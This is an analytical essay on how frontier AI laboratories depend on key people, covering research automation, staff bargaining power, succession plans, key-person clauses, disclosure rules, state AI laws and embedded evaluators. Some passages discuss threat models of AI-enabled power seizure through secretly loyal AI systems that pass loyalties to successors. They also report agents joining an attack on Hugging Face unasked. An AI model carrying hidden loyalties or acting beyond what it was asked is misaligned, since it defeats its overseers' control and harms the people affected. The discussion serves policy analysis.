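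Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could also build secret loyalties into systems that others use, and if AI systems design their successors, they might pass those loyalties on. Finally, a few people could keep the most powerful AI abilities to themselves. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies and governments set rules for how AI systems may be used internally, have auditors look for hidden loyalties, and give several groups access to advanced abilities.

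A seizure of power would require far more than a loyal research department. Governments have armies and courts, and competing laboratories are usually only months behind. Davidson and colleagues reply that a laboratory whose AI systems speed up its own research could quickly lengthen its lead, and that secretly loyal systems might end up in the army itself. Their argument therefore depends on AI reaching levels of ability and trust that it may never reach, although the harm would be severe if it did. Safety and shared access are already in some tension. OpenAI limits Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, which makes misuse by outsiders less likely but concentrates those abilities in fewer hands.

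The effect on staff bargaining power depends on much weaker assumptions. Suppose AI systems lead a share *a* of a laboratory's research, and ordinary staff must still supervise a share *s* of that AI-led work. If a fraction *x* of the staff leave and nobody takes over their work, the laboratory loses *x*[(1 − *a*) + *as*] of its research. The table shows the loss if half the staff leave.

| Share of research that AI leads | Loss if all AI-led work needs staff supervision | Loss if only a tenth of it does |
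|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 26% | 50% | 38% |
| 90% | 50% | About 10% |

If AI leads 90% of the research but needs staff to supervise all of that work, the staff's threat to leave is as strong as before automation. If only a tenth of that work needs supervision, losing even 97% of the staff would reduce research by only about 18%. The staff's bargaining power therefore depends more on how much supervision the AI systems need than on how much work they do.

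### How far automation has gone

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company published these figures in September and used its own models to make the ratings. The ratings may have been too generous, but the same bias would probably have affected both months, so the increase is more convincing than the exact level. Claude did this work under human supervision, so the figure gives a value for a in the formula but little information about s.

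Other evidence suggests that s is still high. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have since come out.

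This could change quickly. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that AI systems can't create their successors today but might be able to soon. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making automated research the core of its business plan, since the company says it will lose to its rivals without such research. A laboratory that believed it would lose without automated research would have a strong reason to reduce the need for supervision.

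Amodei's November essay also includes a small restraint on automated research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable, though the company may use the model for safety and security work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a wait would give employees time to examine a model and object before the laboratory uses it to develop the next one. Tech Trenches answers that Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work, so the rule depends on the company's honesty.

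### Whether people would still matter

If people keep choosing what to research, automation may concentrate staff bargaining power rather than eliminate it. Engineers who write code and run experiments would be the first to become easier to replace. The few people who decide which experiments are worth running would direct far more work than before, and their departure could do more damage. A threat to quit might then need ten signatures instead of 700. A group that small is easier to organise, but also easier for a chief executive to win over with money or promotion.

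AI systems trained on a laboratory's own records may eventually learn that judgement too. The laboratory would then depend less on its star researchers, and a rival would gain less by hiring one of them. This would benefit a laboratory worried about losing its founders. It would also be good for safety if a brilliant but reckless researcher could no longer get his way by threatening to resign. But it would also be easier to ignore a careful researcher who threatened to resign over a dangerous release.

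Leaders who replaced staff with AI systems would also have to trust those systems. In METR's account of the attack on Hugging Face, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in something nobody had asked them to do. A chief executive who lost most of his safety staff might keep most of his research output but lose the people who would notice when it went wrong. As long as AI systems act in ways nobody requested, he has a reason to keep employees who can say no. More obedient systems would remove that reason, unless developers also train them to refuse seriously harmful orders from the company's leaders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. Even then, leaders who control the training could try to stop the systems from refusing, and someone else would have to be able to detect the change.

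Staff pressure is not always worth preserving. In 2023 it restored a chief executive whom the board had lawfully dismissed, and at Anthropic it could help the founders overrule the Trust. If employees mostly side with their leaders, automation would weaken the protection that staff pressure sometimes gives those leaders against their boards. A board could then dismiss a chief executive without fearing that the company would suddenly lose its workforce, provided that the AI systems followed the company's instructions rather than the chief executive's.

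Automation would strengthen the corporate backers in either case. A laboratory with mostly human researchers can still write code, analyse old results and plan experiments for a while after losing its chips. If its researchers are AI systems running on those chips, a supplier that withdraws computing power would stop the research as well as the service to customers.

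## Succession plans, contracts and laws that limit the dependence

The companies that supply a laboratory's chips also depend on key people. On 12 November 2026 Jensen Huang, who had run Nvidia for 33 years, resigned as chief executive with immediate effect. Nvidia's board had been looking into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. It made the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive the same day, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to most frontier laboratories and had promised OpenAI $30 billion, so Huang's exit mattered to companies that had no say in choosing his successor.

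### A successor chosen in advance

The simplest protection is an emergency successor, whom the board chooses in advance to take over at once. When Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, Colette Kress, its finance chief for 13 years, became interim CEO, and the board promised that customers' orders and planned products would not suffer. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation* reports that the board also appointed the company's first chairman, Harvey Jones.

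Nvidia's shares still fell by more than 14% early that day, before recovering part of the loss. Nvidia was worth about $4 trillion, so the fall came to more than half a trillion dollars. Investors were also reacting to the inquiry and to questions about Nvidia's chip sales in Asia, so the fall doesn't measure what Huang alone was worth. Kress also kept her old job, so Nvidia depended on her for two roles.

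OpenAI also had a stand-in ready in November 2023, Mira Murati, but she lasted only two days. She was then the first to sign the staff letter demanding Altman's return, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Even a capable successor is little help to directors if she sides with the chief executive they have just dismissed.

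OpenAI has not publicly named a human successor to Altman. In an interview relayed by *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026), Altman said he ultimately wanted to hand the company over to an AI system, but that would not help if he left tomorrow. Greg Brockman is the obvious candidate because he already runs OpenAI day to day (Parekh, 2026, *AI*, citing The Verge). But Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023, so although he would be a good choice if Altman fell ill, he would be a risky one if the board removed Altman.

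Anthropic has a written rule for what happens to its founders' votes when fewer than three of them remain, but it has not publicly named a successor to Dario Amodei. Its president is his sister, so if the directors dismissed him against his will, they would probably need a replacement from outside the founding group.

### Key-person clauses and insurance

A key-person clause lets a funder act when a named person leaves. In a venture capital fund, if certain partners leave or no longer give the fund most of their time, the clause usually stops the managers from making new investments until the investors approve a replacement. In a loan, the clause can let the lender demand early repayment. Similarly, Musk refused in 2017 to give OpenAI more money until his co-founders firmly committed to stay.

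No frontier laboratory is publicly known to have such a clause in its main contracts. SpaceX owed $29.1 billion at the end of March 2026. In its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, the company warned that lenders could demand early repayment if it broke the terms of its loans, but this warning did not mention Musk's departure. The usual fund clause would be a poor fit for Musk because, according to Moneywise, SpaceX told investors that he "does not devote his full time and attention" to the company.

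A clause that lets a backer withhold money if the chief executive leaves protects the backer, but it can make the laboratory more dependent on the chief executive. Suppose the backer has paid $10 billion of a promised $30 billion. The board could then dismiss the chief executive only if it could do without the remaining $20 billion or if the backer accepted a successor. A less harmful clause would exclude dismissals by the board. It might instead take effect if, say, three of ten named researchers left within six months, although those researchers could then threaten to trigger it by leaving.

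Key-person insurance pays the company if a named employee dies or, under some policies, becomes disabled. SpaceX told investors, "We do not maintain key-person life insurance on Mr. Musk." A policy would have made little difference, although 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Question About Elon Musk That SpaceX Refuses to Answer* (2026) argues that the lack of one should make small investors pause. HSBC's insurance business set a world record in 2024 when it sold a $250 million life policy in Hong Kong. Nvidia's shareholders lost more than 2,000 times that amount on paper on the morning Huang resigned.

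Insurance also doesn't pay out when someone resigns, joins a competitor or loses a fight with the board, and nearly every important person who has left a frontier laboratory so far has left in one of these ways. It could still be worth buying for a start-up with a few dozen staff, which might need the money to pay salaries while it looks for a new leader.

### What companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business, including its reliance on particular people. SpaceX called itself "highly dependent on the continued service and performance of Mr. Musk" and, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026), also calls him the "driving force" behind its growth. Anthropic likewise linked its mission and culture to its founders and senior executives in its prospectus.

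Investors already knew most of this, but SpaceX was more informative about its engineers. It said that a tight labour market had already made them harder to recruit, especially for its AI business, and that it had lost new employees to competitors before recouping its investment in training them. It did not say how many had left or which skills it was short of. Such warnings are also easy to miss. Anthropic's take up 93 pages, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* concentrates on existential danger, hackers and lawsuits.

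Disclosure rules require a company to describe its dependence but not to reduce it. A company listed in the United States must also announce within four business days that a director or one of its top officers is leaving. Anthropic and SpaceX now have this duty. But they don't have to announce the departure of a head of pretraining who is not one of those officers, even if she would be harder to replace than the finance chief. OpenAI does not have this duty yet because it is still private, though it reportedly aims to list in 2027.

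### Written records and shared work

A laboratory can reduce its reliance on tacit knowledge by recording failed experiments as well as successful ones, and by making sure that at least two people can do each critical job. Many banks require certain employees to take two consecutive weeks off each year, so that colleagues covering their work can discover any fraud. As a simple test of its backup staff, a laboratory could require the same leave of the engineer who usually rescues failing training runs, and see whether anyone else can rescue them.

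OpenAI's second-in-command, Fidji Simo, went on sick leave in April 2026. Brockman took over her product work, while Jason Kwon, Sarah Friar and Denise Dresser covered the business side, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back*. Dresser also took on most of Brad Lightcap's job. By late August, Simo, Lightcap and Dresser had all given up their posts, and Brockman's responsibilities had grown with each exit. OpenAI had enough deputies to keep operating, but it came to rely more on Brockman, one of its founders.

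Employees also have a reason not to share what they know. If a researcher is the only person who can do something worth $100 million a year, she can ask for a large share of that value, and each colleague she trains weakens her bargaining position. Laboratories therefore have to reward people for documenting their work and training deputies, perhaps by making both a condition of promotion.

### Laws that apply whoever is in charge

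California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A new chief executive inherits this duty and can weaken the framework, but the company must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. The law probably works more through embarrassment and the risk of investor lawsuits than through fines.

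SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law. They can report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

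OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 expose a gap in this protection. Tomek Korbak says he lost his job over his contacts with METR, an outside assessor, and the law doesn't protect employees' reports to outside assessors. His warnings inside the company might be protected, depending on how specific they were. Researchers who aren't sure which conversations the law covers have good reason to keep quiet.

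Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, which should show whether a company keeps its published commitments. Their value will depend on who picks the auditor and which records the auditor can see. A laboratory could also release a model and replace it between two audits.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. WXXI News and Mondaq report that developers had to register from November 2026, before the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As signed in December 2025, the act had no whistleblower protection of its own. SpaceX lists the California and New York laws among the rules that could "delay or halt deployment" of AI products. Congress could replace state laws with a weaker national one.

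None of these laws requires a laboratory to have a successor or a second expert for any critical job. Their heavier duties also do not apply to some of the laboratories that depend most on a few people. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had no product by the end of 2025 and was far below California's revenue threshold.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in outside evaluators, who could see problems before a release and would not report to the chief executive. If the evaluators also held no shares, they would lose nothing when a delay lowered the share price.

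The promises were still largely untested in December. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic's prospectus still included its commitment, and OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Neither company had published a finding from an embedded evaluator that its leaders had opposed. A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can send them away, limit what they see or choose friendlier ones. A contract would help if it let evaluators publish without the company's permission and guaranteed them access for a fixed period, even after a change of leadership.

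Evaluators depend on key people too. When OpenAI dismissed Korbak, METR lost the contact who knew best what to ask for and where to find it. Each evaluator should have several contacts inside the laboratory and direct access to its records.

### Whether any of this would have changed November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, most of the staff threatened to follow him. The table shows how each measure would probably have affected the directors.

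| Measure | Help to the directors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Successor chosen in advance | Considerable, if staff trusted her | Staff, customers and Microsoft would have known who was taking over |
| Records and trained deputies | Some | Each resignation would have done less damage |
| Key-person clause naming Altman | Harmful | Funders could have withheld money until he returned |
| Key-person insurance | None | It covers death and disability |
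| Disclosure to investors | None | Everyone already knew that Altman mattered |
| Whistleblower law, published framework and audits | Little | The directors had lost trust in Altman, but not over safety |
| Embedded evaluators | Little | They could not have settled whether he misled his colleagues |

The earlier example with invented numbers shows how much the two useful measures could achieve. Staying at OpenAI was worth 6 − 5x points to an employee if a fraction x of her colleagues left, and leaving for Microsoft was worth 5 + 3x, so she would leave if she expected more than 12.5% of them to go. Suppose a trusted successor raises the 6 to 8, and good records and deputies reduce the damage from 5x to 3x. She would then leave only if 5 + 3x > 8 − 3x, which means she would have to expect more than half of her colleagues to go.

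The early count of signatures, 66% of the staff, was above even that threshold. Fewer people would presumably have signed if they had trusted the successor, so the directors might have won, but the outcome would still have been close because of Microsoft's offer. Without the offer, the two measures would have been enough to keep the staff, because leaving was worth only 2 points, while staying would have been worth at least 5 even if everyone else left.

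A laboratory needs to make it harder for one company to hire all its staff. Using several cloud suppliers helps, because no single backer then provides all the computers the staff work on. Merger review is too slow to help in the first week after staff start to leave. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority cleared Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team almost six months after the team moved.

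A standing succession plan could also have won the directors some allies despite their secrecy. A board that reviews its emergency plan every year can introduce the successor to major investors and suppliers without revealing any intention to use the plan.

The legal measures would matter much more if a board removed its chief executive for hiding a dangerous test result. The directors could support the decision with an evaluator's report or a whistleblower's complaint, and staff would have evidence to weigh against their loyalty and their shares. The laws would also apply to a large company that hired the staff. Microsoft, for example, would now have to publish a safety framework for any frontier models that OpenAI's former staff built there, though this is a much weaker check than the non-profit's power to appoint the board.

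### Slower companies and safer managers

These measures take up time that a laboratory could spend on its next model. If 20 leading researchers each spent 5% of their time on records and training deputies, the laboratory would lose the equivalent of one researcher's work. That seems worthwhile if it prevents even one failed training run that costs many millions of dollars. Auditors and outside evaluators may be a greater burden, because staff have to answer their questions during the busiest weeks, just before a release. But if Anthropic could delay a model by six weeks, a large laboratory can probably spare a few days for an evaluator. A start-up that is short of money has a stronger case for lighter rules.

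Critics are right that some protections entrench managers. A key-person clause or a very large severance payment makes the chief executive more expensive to dismiss. Even a succession plan can entrench him if he chooses the successor, because he can pick someone who would never take the job against his wishes. The outside directors should make the choice and meet the candidates regularly without him. He may resist this, since a good successor makes him easier to replace.
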